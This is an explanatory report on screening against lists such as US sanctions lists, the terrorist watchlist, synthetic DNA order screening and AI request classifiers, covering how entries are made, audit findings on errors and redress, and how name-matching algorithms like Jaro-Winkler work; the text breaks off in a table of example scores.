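# Screening for AI-enabled misuse: what sanctions lists and the No Fly List show about lists, matching, evasion and redress

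## What list screening is and where it is used against AI misuse

List screening is the practice of comparing a person, an order or a request with a list before deciding whether to let it through. Banks screen payments, governments and airlines screen passengers, and companies that make DNA to order screen their orders. More recently, AI companies have adopted related checks on their customers and on what those customers ask a model to do.

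A screening system works in steps. Someone compiles a list, and software compares each new input with the entries and raises an alert if the input resembles one of them. A reviewer looks at the alert, and the operator then gives or refuses access. The last step, correcting errors, is sometimes skipped. Different organizations often handle different steps. For example, the US Treasury writes the main American sanctions list, but each bank chooses its own matching software and decides how strict to make it, so a bank with poor matching can make bad decisions even when the list is accurate.

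### One payment through the chain

In an invented example, a furniture shop in Ohio asks its bank to send $8,000 to a supplier abroad, Anton Velik. A few weeks earlier, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added a man named Antun Velik to its public list of Specially Designated Nationals, the SDN List. US citizens, residents and companies must freeze the property of anyone on that list and may not deal with them. Besides a name, real entries, such as those in OFAC's *Cuba-related Designations; Issuance of Cuba-related Frequently Asked Question* (2026), can include a date and place of birth, a nationality and a passport number. These details, called identifiers, tell apart people with similar names.

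The bank's software compares the supplier's name with every entry on the list and gives each pair a similarity score. The bank has set its threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert, at 85 out of 100. The supplier's name scores 94 against a listed man's name, so the payment stops and an employee reviews it. The payment message has a name and an address but no date of birth, so the employee has to ask the shop for one. The supplier was born in 1988 and the listed man in 1961. The alert is a false match, an alert on an input that the list is not meant to catch, and the bank sends the money. Unless the bank records the result, next month's payment to the same supplier will probably stop too.

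If the identifiers had agreed, the bank would have had to freeze the money. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes at this point:

- The bank *blocks* the funds if a listed person has an interest in them. The money goes into a separate interest-bearing account. It still belongs to the listed person, who cannot move it.
- The bank *rejects* the transaction if the law forbids it but no blocked person is involved, as can happen with a payment connected to a sanctioned country.
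- The bank *processes* the transaction if there is no true match, or if an exemption or a government licence covers it.

A bank that blocks or rejects must report this to OFAC within ten business days, and it must keep its records for ten years.

The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose the software had scored a payment to the listed man himself at 80. The employee would have received no alert, and the bank would have sent the money. This is a missed match, an input that the list is meant to catch but the system lets through. A threshold of 75 would have caught the payment, but it would also have stopped more payments to people like the furniture supplier.

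The burden of false alerts depends largely on the base rate, the share of screened inputs that are truly of the kind sought. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month and ten of them go to listed people, a base rate of one in 100,000. If the software flags all ten and raises 2,000 alerts in total, its precision (the share of alerts that are true matches) is 10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5 percent. Even though the software missed nothing, the bank's staff would have to clear 1,990 innocent payments to find the ten.

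FINRA's *Notice To Members 95-97*, a circular to US securities firms, describes a real case from the 1990s in which list screening revealed what firms had not learned from dealing with a customer. A US bank blocked a transfer to the American securities account of a lawyer in Geneva. Two brokers and two clearing firms had handled his business for quite some time and understood that he and his family had excellent reputations. But the US government had identified him as an agent of the Iraqi government, and from November 1994 the law required firms to block his assets.

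### Sanctions lists and the No Fly List

American financial sanctions are older than the list that banks now screen against. OFAC traces its origins to an office that the Treasury set up in 1940, after Germany invaded Norway, to stop the Nazi government from seizing the foreign assets of occupied countries. OFAC itself dates from December 1950, when President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction. (The National Archives' *Records of the Office of Foreign Assets Control* puts its establishment in 1962; before that it was a division of another Treasury office.) Such measures applied to whole countries. Lists of named people and companies belonged to particular sanctions programmes. An amendment to OFAC's rules on Iraq (OFAC, 1995) refers to a "comprehensive SDN list", published on 17 November 1994, which combined names from five sets of regulations. OFAC said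 it published the list to make the public more aware of who was on it and to make the prohibitions easier to follow.

The list then took on new purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *International Narcotics Trafficking Sanctions* (2018) reports that President Clinton ordered sanctions on Colombian drug traffickers in 1995 and that Congress extended them to traffickers worldwide in 1999. It counted 1,209 individuals and 1,170 entities under the drug programmes alone by June 2018. The list also includes terrorists, weapons proliferators, human rights abusers, and some ships and aircraft. The stated aim is to change listed people's behaviour by shutting them out of the US financial system. The list can be public partly because a sanction depends in part on its target, and everyone who might deal with the target, knowing about it.

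The No Fly List has a different purpose and is secret. The US government created it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep people it considers a terrorist threat off aircraft. It is a subset of the terrorist watchlist, the government's non-public dataset of known or suspected terrorists, which the FBI-run Threat Screening Center maintains. *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the criteria for the No Fly List. The government must know or reasonably suspect that the person is engaged in terrorism, has been, or intends to be. The person must also pose a particular kind of threat, such as an attack on an aircraft or on the United States itself, or a violent act of terrorism that the person is capable of carrying out. No one on the list may board a flight to, from or over the United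 States. The government's general policy is not to confirm or deny that a person is on the wider watchlist.

Agencies now use that watchlist well beyond airports. GAO's examples include passports, security clearances, immigration benefits and background checks for firearms. The Department of Homeland Security's Privacy Office warned in its *No-Fly Report* (2006) that the criteria for putting people on such lists could become less focused as the lists were used in more settings.

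### A wrong entry and a wrong match

Both systems can wrongly stop a person in two ways. The list may contain an entry that should not be there, because the information behind it was false or has gone out of date. Or the entry may be correct, but the software or the reviewer has matched it to somebody else.

The remedy depends on whether a person is on the list or has been mistaken for someone who is. In the invented case, changing the SDN List would not help Anton Velik, because he is not on it. OFAC advises people like him to show the bank an official identity document and the result of a search on OFAC's website, so that the bank can see the discrepancy. If the bank has already frozen the money, he can apply to OFAC for a licence to release it. Antun Velik, who is on the list, would have to petition OFAC to remove him, and better matching at the bank would not help. The same distinction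 applies in airline screening. A traveller whom officials have confused with someone on the watchlist can go onto a Cleared List, which the Transportation Security Administration checks to avoid repeating the mistake. A traveller who is wrongly on the watchlist needs the Threat Screening Center to remove the entry.

Redress is the means by which a person can learn of a wrong listing or a wrong match, contest it and have it corrected. GAO figures give some idea of how common each error is. Between December 2021 and September 2023, the government's redress programme for travellers received 289 inquiries from US citizens, nationals or permanent residents who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. Only 21 were cases of mistaken identity, where better name matching could have helped. In another 88, the government took the person off the watchlist; better matching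 could not have helped these people because they were actually on the list.

The ratio is limited evidence. Some of those 88 entries may have been justified when the government made them, since a person can, for instance, later break off contact with a suspected terrorist. The figures also cover only people who applied, and most people on the list do not know they are on it.

### DNA orders, AI customers and AI requests

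The oldest of the three newer systems screens orders for synthetic DNA. A laboratory can send a supplier a genetic sequence online and receive the molecule by post. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first private steps against misuse from that demonstration. Screening software followed in the mid-2000s and voluntary government guidance in 2010. The supplier checks both the order and the buyer, as the Center for Health Security (2025), a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, recommends for every provider. It searches the order for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that policy treats as linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. According to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the US engineering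 biology consortium EBRC, the 2010 guidance had suppliers compare each span of 200 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, with large databases and check whether the closest match was unique to something on the government's list of Select Agents and Toxins.

The list used to screen DNA orders is a list of sequences, while the SDN List and the No Fly List are mainly lists of people. When reviewing an alert about a person, a date of birth can be enough to settle whether they are the one on the list, but the reviewer of a DNA order may have to ask what the sequence does and why this buyer wants it.

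Checks on the customers of AI models come from a related banking practice, the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a customer is and whether they may have the product, before or during service. Some AI companies now ask for proof of identity before giving users access to certain models or functions. These checks can include looking up the customer's name on a sanctions list, but the list cannot establish whether customers are who they claim to be or what they intend to do.

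The third new system screens the requests themselves. The company starts from a list of topics, such as help with making a biological weapon, but the process is less like sanctions screening. Software can compare names or DNA sequences as strings of characters, but a forbidden request has no fixed wording, so AI companies use classifiers, which are models trained on examples to judge whether a text belongs to a category. A classifier still has a threshold, false matches and missed matches, and somebody may still have to review its alerts, but a refused user has no list entry to dispute.

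Most of these lists are denylists, which contain the people, organisations, sequences or topics that the operator will refuse or examine. Everything else goes through. An allowlist contains those approved in advance, and the operator refuses everyone else or gives them a lesser service. The US government's PreCheck programme uses an allowlist to give approved travellers faster security screening, and an AI company uses one when it reserves some functions for verified customers. The choice between the two determines how the operator treats someone it knows nothing about. A denylist of people lets a first-time offender through, while an allowlist may exclude an honest newcomer without institutional backing.

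### Why AI has raised the demand for screening

The clearest statement of the case is the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a June open letter organised with another think tank, the Institute for Progress. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did Meta's chief AI officer. They asked Congress to require makers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that produce it, to check for sequences of concern, verify that customers are legitimate and keep records of orders. The records are meant to cover what the sequence check misses, including sequences that would not look worrying one at a time.

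The argument is that a would-be attacker needs both knowledge and materials, and that for a long time the difficulty of acquiring the knowledge provided much of the protection. AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, and the signatories see "a real possibility" that the knowledge barrier will erode. If it does, more of the protection will have to come from controlling materials, which suppliers can still do by refusing DNA orders.

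The argument is weakest at the step from answering questions to making a weapon, and the signatories concede that the evidence on present-day risk is "genuinely mixed". They add that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, which helps to explain why Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed alongside the company heads. So did executives of DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Their support is good evidence that large suppliers can tolerate a mandate, but weaker evidence about the burden on small ones, because a firm that already pays for screening gains when its competitors have to pay as well.

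Biological agents accounted for 0.02 percent of all historical terrorist attacks, according to a study cited in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The case for screening therefore rests on how much harm a single attack could do, and nearly all of suppliers' alerts are likely to concern legitimate customers.

When the letter appeared, American suppliers had no general legal duty to screen. Under a 2023 executive order, the federal government had made screening a condition of research funding, but a second order in 2025 reversed this, as Epstein and colleagues recount. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill that would require sellers to screen both orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. Three weeks after the letter, Senator Ossoff (2026), a Georgia Democrat, quoted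 its warning when he wrote to the director of the White House science office.

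## How people and companies get onto lists, and how the lists go wrong

The US Treasury compiles a file of evidence before adding a person or company to the SDN List, then publishes the name. For the terrorist watchlist, several agencies pass names along a chain in secret, often on less evidence. Federal auditors have examined the watchlist repeatedly since 2005, so its faults are unusually well documented.

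### A sanctions designation

Most sanctions programmes designate people and companies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the president to block foreign interests in property after declaring a national emergency. The president then signs an executive order describing who qualifies. A typical order covers people who engaged in the targeted conduct, people who gave them material support, and companies they own or control. The Treasury decides who meets the description, usually in consultation with the State Department.

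OFAC's investigators next assemble the evidence. They use company registers, financial records, press reports and classified intelligence, and write a memorandum that cites a document for each claim about the target. Government lawyers check that the file satisfies the order. Other departments can object, for instance because the designation would disrupt a criminal investigation. No judge has to approve the decision. OFAC does not warn the target at this stage, because that would give it time to move its money.

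OFAC then publishes the entry with the identifiers it has found, and the Treasury usually issues a press release giving its unclassified reasons. Banks must act on the entry at once. Good identifiers protect those who are not on the list, such as the furniture shop's supplier in the invented case.

### A watchlist nomination

Intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement agencies nominate people to the watchlist. The usual standard is the reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism that the No Fly List also requires. The nomination must also contain enough identifiers for a screener to recognise the person, as GAO explains. The route for someone under FBI investigation for international terrorism appears in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009):

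1. The FBI field office that opens the investigation has ten working days to send a nomination form to a unit at headquarters.
2. The unit checks the form for errors and forwards it within 24 hours to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which pools the government's intelligence on terrorism.
3. NCTC reviews the nomination and enters the person in its own classified database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE).
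4. An unclassified extract goes to the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI renamed the Threat Screening Center in 2025. The center makes the final decision and adds the record to the watchlist.
5. Every night the center exports the watchlist to the databases that border officers, visa officials, police and airline screeners use.

GAO's 2025 outline has the same sequence. Only the FBI can make nominations for purely domestic terrorism, and these do not go through NCTC. TIDE, which is much larger than the watchlist, held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*.

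The extract in the fourth step contains identifiers but not the classified grounds for suspicion. A border officer can therefore check whether a traveller is the person in the record, but not whether that person belongs on the list.

### How much evidence each list requires

American courts developed the reasonable suspicion standard for brief police stops in the street. It requires specific facts and sensible inferences from them, which is more than a hunch but less than the probable cause that police need for an arrest. OFAC can list a target if it has reason to believe that the target meets a criterion in the order. If the target sues, a court checks only whether the evidence file adequately supports the decision.

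| List | What officials must conclude | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| SDN List | There is reason to believe that the target meets a legal criterion | US persons freeze its property and stop dealing with it |
| Terrorist watchlist, default category | There is reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism | Extra scrutiny, and sometimes refusal of an immigration benefit |
| No Fly List | The same, and the person poses a particular kind of violent threat | No flights to, from or over the United States |
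| "Watchlist exceptions" | The person has a connection to a suspected terrorist but does not meet the reasonable suspicion standard | Loss of faster airport screening, or extra immigration checks |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that a company acts against US security or foreign policy interests | Exporters need a licence, which the department will probably refuse |
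| Commerce Department's Unverified List | Officials could not complete a check on the company | Exporters lose some exemptions and need a signed statement |

All of these standards are lower than the one in an ordinary civil lawsuit, where a plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. A company on the Unverified List may have done nothing wrong, since the usual obstacle to inspection is a foreign government that will not cooperate. If that government delays for 60 days, the company moves to the harsher Entity List.

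A person can reach the watchlist early in an FBI inquiry. In 2009, FBI policy required agents to nominate every subject of an international terrorism investigation, including people they were investigating only to find out whether any link to terrorism existed. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, a 2025 article by critics of the system, objects that officials can nominate people who probably do not meet the criteria. Officials may also consider race, religion or national origin, as long as it is not the sole reason for the nomination.

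The first objection applies to any list based on suspicion. It is weak where an entry leads only to a second look, and much stronger where an entry stops someone from flying. The second is harder to answer. The article cites an analysis of leaked watchlist data by the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, which found that almost all the names were Muslim. Names alone cannot show how many entries lacked good evidence, but they do indicate that the mistakes mostly affect Muslim travellers.

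### Inconsistent, duplicate and thin records

In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General tested 105 watchlist records that were subject to the screening center's routine quality checks. It found that 38 percent of them had errors or inconsistencies that the checks had missed. This showed that routine checking was weak, though it was not an error rate for the whole watchlist, which then held over 700,000 records. The center's staff did better in special projects that targeted particular groups of records.

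Some of the faults kept suspects out of screeners' databases. The center ran two linked copies of the watchlist that should have been identical, but the auditors found that they differed by 18 records on one test day and 38 on another. A few months earlier, staff had discovered 2,682 records that no screening system was receiving. Of these, 2,118 should not have been on the watchlist. Another eight did belong on it, so they had to be nominated again.

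Agencies also did not always share details. FBI analysts often added information from case files to the police database without sending it to NCTC, so border and visa officials never received it. In a sample of 50 FBI additions and changes, the auditors found 16 records on international terrorists whose details differed between systems.

Duplicate records had increased since the previous audit in 2005. They slow the search when an officer calls about a possible match. They can also be dangerous, because two records on the same person may give different instructions for handling an encounter, and the officer may rely on the less complete one.

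An accurate record can still contain too little detail to distinguish its subject from other people. Between December 2003 and May 2007, screeners and police contacted the center more than 99,000 times about possible matches, and in 43.4 percent of cases the person was not the one listed. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2025), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, also studied the watchlist and, according to Just Security, found that 40 percent of people initially flagged as possible matches were not on it. The two figures may count slightly different encounters, and common names would cause some false matches however complete the records were, but the figures suggest little improvement in almost two decades.

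The agencies have recently tried to fix this. The FBI now requires more identifying information for new entries and planned to remove older entries that fall short, according to Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023), which drew on a CBS investigation. The board described a new kind of identifying detail, introduced in 2023 and applied to the whole watchlist in 2024, but the agencies would not let it publish what the detail was. The board recommended that the government find out whether the change had made misidentification less common.

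### Stale entries and weak evidence

For the 2009 audit, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General selected 216 terrorism investigations that the FBI's offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis had opened or closed between fiscal year 2006 and the first half of fiscal year 2008. The auditors compared each case file with the watchlist paperwork.

FBI policy generally requires the bureau to remove a person from the watchlist when the investigation closes. The bureau had failed to do so in 8 percent of the closed cases and had not acted in time in 72 percent. Removal took 60 days on average, according to a passage of the audit quoted by the Charity & Security Network. When agents had learned a new identifying detail, such as a passport number, the responsible agent had not updated the record in 67 percent of cases.

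The bureau was also slow to add people. It missed its own deadlines for 78 percent of new nominations, and in 15 percent of the investigations it left out at least one person its policy required it to nominate. Several people whose names matched those of subjects nominated late or not at all tried to cross US borders while those subjects were not on the list.

Three of the FBI's 56 field offices are too few to represent the whole bureau, but the auditors also obtained a list of all 68,669 watchlist identities attributed to the FBI in February 2008. About 24,000 of these, or 35 percent, belonged to cases with no current terrorism designation. Not all 24,000 were necessarily errors, since some of the cases just had an outdated classification. In a sample, though, the auditors found many people whom the FBI had been right to list but should later have removed. One had stayed on the watchlist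 for nearly five years after the case closed.

The evidence was worst where nominations had bypassed the normal review. The FBI division that handles fingerprints and criminal records had been sending names straight to NCTC, often with little or no explanation of how the person was connected to terrorism. It had no working procedure for updating or removing the names, so they could stay indefinitely. The FBI had also nominated at least 73 people through intelligence reports, some of which relied on information from sources overseas, and had no procedure for removing those people either. An entry can even have no evidence behind it. In 2004, an FBI agent put the Stanford doctoral student Rahinah Ibrahim on the No Fly List by ticking the wrong boxes on a form.

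### What the agencies have fixed since

By 2014 the FBI had dealt with the missing names. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's management of terrorist watchlist nominations* (2014), the office's sixth audit in this area, identified no investigation subjects whom the bureau had failed to nominate, according to Courthouse News. The auditors blamed continuing delays on "redundant and inefficient processes" at headquarters. Some agents were still holding back names because they had received inconsistent instructions.

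Removing old names has been harder. In 2023 national security officials told CBS that some people on the watchlist should probably come off, but that the center had too few staff to audit every file regularly. The oversight board confirmed in 2025 that the government prioritizes new information over reviewing what it already holds. The board recommended a formal procedure for periodic reviews and asked the government to assess whether recording information in a person's favour, alongside the grounds for suspicion, made the watchlist more accurate.

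The board also reported that about a third of the 268 listed Americans who sought redress in 2022 and 2023 came off the watchlist. This probably does not add to GAO's evidence on removals, because the two bodies were almost certainly describing the same people. GAO counted 289 inquiries, and subtracting the 21 cases of mistaken identity also leaves 268.

In March 2025, GAO recommended some basic controls that were missing. It asked for a process for NCTC to review its nominations of US persons (citizens, nationals and permanent residents) every year, and for deadlines for NCTC to act on removals. The screening center was supposed to review US persons on the watchlist biannually, but GAO found that it needed a way to monitor whether it was meeting its own schedule. GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, which accepted all of them. By August 2025 they had completed one, which required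 the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office to track how long it takes to answer certain redress inquiries.

Even if the agencies carried out the other 23, the reviews of individual entries would cover only a small part of the watchlist, because fewer than 6,000 of the roughly 1.1 million people on it in August 2024 were US persons. The oversight board is poorly placed to follow up. Days after it published its report, President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, who made up most of the board, and in Just Security's assessment this effectively shut it down.

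### Why lists grow

Published figures for the size of the watchlist are hard to compare because some count people and others count records, and a person with several aliases can have several records.

| Date | Size | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | about 120,000 | People, according to CBS News (2023) |
| April 2007 | over 700,000 | Records, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General |
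| September 2008 | about 400,000 | People, by the screening center's estimate |
| December 2008 | over 1.1 million | Records, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General |
| 2017 | 1.16 million | People, according to CBS News |
| End of 2023 | about 2 million | People, according to CBS News |
| August 2024 | about 1.1 million | People, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |

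The figures for September 2008 and August 2024 are the best to compare, since both came from the screening center and count individuals. By that measure, the watchlist almost tripled in 16 years. CBS's figure of 2 million conflicts with the board's. CBS may have received a count of records rather than people, or the FBI may have removed many entries with little information in the months between. No one has publicly confirmed either explanation.

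Part of the growth must reflect new information the government has gained. But the officials who decide on entries also risk more by leaving out a dangerous person than by including a harmless one. If someone they left out later carries out an attack, investigators will find the missing nomination and ask who was responsible. A harmless person who is listed is the one harmed, and usually cannot complain because they do not know about the entry. Agencies also have to deal with new intelligence every day, while an old record can go untouched for years without causing them any trouble.

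Officials have faced more scrutiny for leaving one man off the watchlist than for any stale entry. In November 2009, the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab warned the US embassy in Nigeria about his son. NCTC had a record of the son in TIDE, but nobody moved him to the watchlist, and on 25 December he tried to bomb an airliner on its way to Detroit. The failure led to public inquiries, and the inspector general examined its effects in the 2014 audit.

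The FBI's record fits this explanation. Within five years of the 2009 audit, the FBI had stopped leaving suspects off the list, but in 2023 officials were still describing a backlog of people to remove. The comparison is rough, since the audits used different samples and the FBI is only one of the nominating agencies.

Sometimes the procedure makes a list more likely to grow. The interagency committee that runs the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

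### The case for broad lists

The agencies can reasonably answer that some needless entries are justified. Even the inspector general, who criticised the watchlist in 2007, warned that a single omission could have "enormous consequences". For most people on the watchlist, an entry does not lead to an automatic refusal. When a state trooper stops a listed driver, the trooper receives a database message advising caution and requesting a call to the center, and the FBI can then learn where the person is. Of the roughly 99,000 contacts up to May 2007, about 53,000 (53.4 percent) were true matches with people on the list. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also credited the watchlist with helping the authorities arrest known or suspected terrorists.

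In these numbers, a true match means only that the person was on the watchlist, whether or not they were dangerous. The Just Security article notes that the government has never publicly demonstrated that the watchlist makes the country safer, and argues that the board should have called for a way to measure this. The defence also depends on keeping the consequences of an entry small. As agencies use the watchlist for more decisions, an entry that was meant to prompt a few questions can contribute to a permanent resident being refused citizenship.

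### Lists that disagree

Before 2003 the federal government kept at least a dozen separate terrorist watchlists, and the screening center's first task was to merge them. US lists of foreign companies are now similarly separate. Lowe's 2026 brief for the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking*, describes at least a dozen, many of them aimed mainly at China. Different agencies write them under different laws, and by default a company's presence on one has not affected the others.

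Some of this disagreement is deliberate, because a ban on investment need not cover the same companies as a ban on goods made with forced labour. Disagreement becomes a problem when two lists are meant to identify the same kind of company. The Pentagon's 1260H List and the Commerce Department's Military End User List both name companies that support China's armed forces, but only the 1260H List includes consumer technology companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and BYD. The Commerce list gives only examples, so an exporter cannot assume that a company missing from it is exempt from the restrictions. Lowe asks whether exporters should now treat every new 1260H company as subject to the Commerce restrictions too.

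The Chinese chip maker YMTC shows the opposite mismatch. It has been on the Entity List since 2022, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology, but it is not on the 1260H List, and Apple has been looking into buying its memory chips. Lowe doubts that Apple could bring a supplier into its complex supply chain without sharing technical knowledge with it, which the Entity List is supposed to prevent.

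Agencies have started to deal with the confusion by borrowing one another's lists. In March 2026 the Pentagon told recipients of its research funding not to use the money to collaborate with organisations on any of ten named lists. In May the White House budget office proposed a similar rule for federal grants in general. Congress has made the 1260H List the default source for a ban on using federal money with certain biotechnology suppliers. In June the Pentagon added GenScript, a large maker of synthetic DNA, to that list, so some American laboratories may have to buy their DNA elsewhere.

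When one agency borrows another's entries, companies can more easily know which names to check. But the borrowing agency does not control those entries and may disagree with some of them. An entry that officials wrote for one purpose also has effects they never considered. Merging the terrorist watchlists similarly closed gaps between agencies but let one bad record reach border posts, consulates and police cars overnight.

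Lowe argues from examples and does not count how often the lists conflict, so the size of the problem is unknown. Under the proposed remedy, mutual recognition, agencies would honour each other's lists where the risk is of the same type, and the agency that made an entry would keep the power to change it. The COINS Act of December 2025 could be a start. It gave the Treasury until 18 December 2026 to set up a process for sharing data with the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon, and for deciding with them whether companies on three existing lists should also face investment bans.

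## How names are matched to a sanctions list

A correct entry on a sanctions list has no effect until software matches it to a customer or a payment. The simplest software would raise an alert only when two names were identical. *Approximate String Comparison and its Effect on an Advanced Record Linkage System* (Porter and Winkler, 1997) describes a US Census Bureau comparison of census records with a follow-up survey of the same people. In pairs of records that belonged to the same person, almost 20 percent of surnames and 25 percent of first names differed by at least one character, and exact comparison would have missed more than 30 percent of the matches.

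A person's name may not exactly match their entry on a sanctions list even when neither contains a typing error. The most common original languages on OFAC's lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, according to *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a 2025 study by Federal Reserve researchers Allen and Hatfield. Names from these languages can have several correct spellings in Latin letters. Word order also varies, and people drop middle names.

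In February 2023 a person under British sanctions against Russia used a UK passport to open an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland. The passport and the sanctions list spelled the name differently. The forename had one changed letter and one extra letter, the surname had one changed letter, and the middle name was missing. The changed letters are common alternatives when Russian names are written in English, but the screening software raised no alert. The bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383 before restricting the account 18 days later. *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), from Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation, describes the case and announces a £160,000 penalty.

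The bank already had the passport spelling in a commercial list of politically exposed persons (people who hold or have held prominent public positions), which it used for a separate check. In OFSI's view, the bank might have avoided the failure with software that recognised the changed letters or a sanctions list that included more spellings. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) advises other firms to ask whether their screening can cope with such variants.

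### Normalisation and the Apple settlement

Matching software usually begins with normalisation, which removes differences irrelevant to identity. It converts names to lower case, strips out punctuation and extra spaces, and replaces abbreviations with a standard form, so that "Ltd" and "Limited" match.

Apple's software failed at this step. On 24 February 2015, OFAC added SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, to the SDN List as a significant foreign narcotics trafficker, along with its director and majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic. ("D.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".) Apple screened its app developers against the new entries the same day, but the software did not match "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's records, to "SIS d.o.o." According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple later attributed the failure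 to the difference between upper and lower case. The full stops also differed.

Apple continued to host SIS's apps and made 47 payments associated with them. It identified SIS as a possible match only in February 2017, after improving its software, but kept paying another company that had taken over some of the apps. Apple voluntarily reported the matter to OFAC and agreed to pay $466,912 to settle.

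The suffix would have mattered less if Apple had compared more than company names. Apple had an address for SIS that matched the one on the list. It had also recorded Stjepanovic's full name as an account administrator, but it screened only the people recorded as developers. Apple has since reconfigured the software to handle capitalisation, spelling variations and each country's business suffixes, and it reviews the settings every year. OFAC advised other companies to screen with all the identifying information on the list.

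Normalisation needs many small rules, and some of them cause new errors. Allen and Hatfield wrote 17 replacements for company names and 37 for addresses. They point out that "St" can mean either "Street" or "Saint". A rule for "Limited" also fails if someone has typed "Lymited". OpenSanctions combines sanctions lists into one database and publishes matching software. Its *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives the "Lymited" example as a known weakness of its company matching.

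### Edit distance, phonetic codes and word order

Once the names are in a standard form, the software measures how similar they are, which banks call fuzzy matching. One common measure, edit distance, counts how many single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one name into the other. The software divides this count by the length of the longer name and subtracts the result from 1 to get a score between 0 and 1. MARTHA and MARHTA differ by two substitutions, so they score 1 − 2/6, or 0.667. This score is low for an obvious typing error because basic edit distance counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as two changes.

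Phonetic codes represent names by sound. The best-known code, Soundex, keeps the first letter of a name and turns the main consonants after it into up to three digits. Consonants that sound alike share a digit, and vowels get none. Martha and Marhta both become M630, so they match despite the typing error. But Michelle and Michael also share a code, M240, while Geraldine and Jeraldine get different ones because their first letters differ. Soundex was designed around English pronunciation, and such phonetic matching does not work on writing systems without an alphabet.

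Neither method works well when the words of a name are in a different order. Token matching handles this by splitting each name into words. A "token sort" puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before comparing them, so "Velik Anton" and "Anton Velik" become identical. A "token set" also compares the words that two names share with each full name, and keeps the highest score. If one name contains every word of the other, the score is 100 out of 100. This catches a listed man who leaves out his middle name, but it also gives a perfect score to "Anton Velik" and "Anton Josip Velik", who may be different people.

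### The Jaro-Winkler formula

OFAC's own public search tool uses a formula from census work. Matthew Jaro devised the original version to link records about the same person, and William Winkler of the Census Bureau extended it in 1990. The formulas below follow Winkler, in *String Comparator Metrics and Enhanced Decision Rules in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*:

Jaro = (c/d + c/r + (c − t)/c) ÷ 3

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × p × (1 − Jaro)

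Here d and r are the lengths of the two names, and c is the number of letters they have in common. Two identical letters count as common only if their positions differ by no more than one less than half the length of the longer name. To find t, the number of transpositions, the software lists the common letters of each name in order, counts the places where the two lists differ, and halves that count. If the names have no letters in common, the score is 0. The value p is the number of letters that match at the start of the names, up to four.

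For MARTHA and MARHTA:

1. Both names have six letters, so common letters can be up to two places apart (6/2 − 1). All six letters qualify, and c is 6.
2. The ordered lists disagree in two places, where one has T, H and the other has H, T. Half of two is one, so t is 1.
3. The Jaro score is (6/6 + 6/6 + 5/6) ÷ 3 = 0.944.
4. The first three letters, MAR, agree, so p is 3. The Jaro-Winkler score is 0.944 + 0.3 × 0.056 = 0.961.

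The bonus for a shared beginning comes from research that found typing errors are least common at the start of a word and more common towards the end. This is a good reason to trust the first letters of a mistyped name, but a weaker reason to trust those of a transliterated name, because the first letter may depend on the spelling system used.

In the invented furniture shop example, the score of 94 for Anton Velik and Antun Velik is their Jaro score. Ten of the eleven characters in each name match, counting the space. Winkler's bonus would raise the score to 96.

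Normalisation can also change the score considerably. If software treats capital and small letters as different characters, "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." have a Jaro-Winkler score of 0.794. Converting both to lower case raises the score to 0.94, and then removing the full stops makes them identical. Apple's software may have used another formula, but with this one, converting to lower case alone would have put the pair above a threshold of 0.85.

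### Why no threshold separates variants from strangers

The scores below are from Porter and Winkler, except for the two spellings of Gaddafi, whose score follows from the same formula.

| Names | Variants of one name? | Jaro | Jaro-Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martha, Marhta | Yes | 0.944 | 0.961 |
| Michelle, Michael | No | 0.869 | 0.921 |
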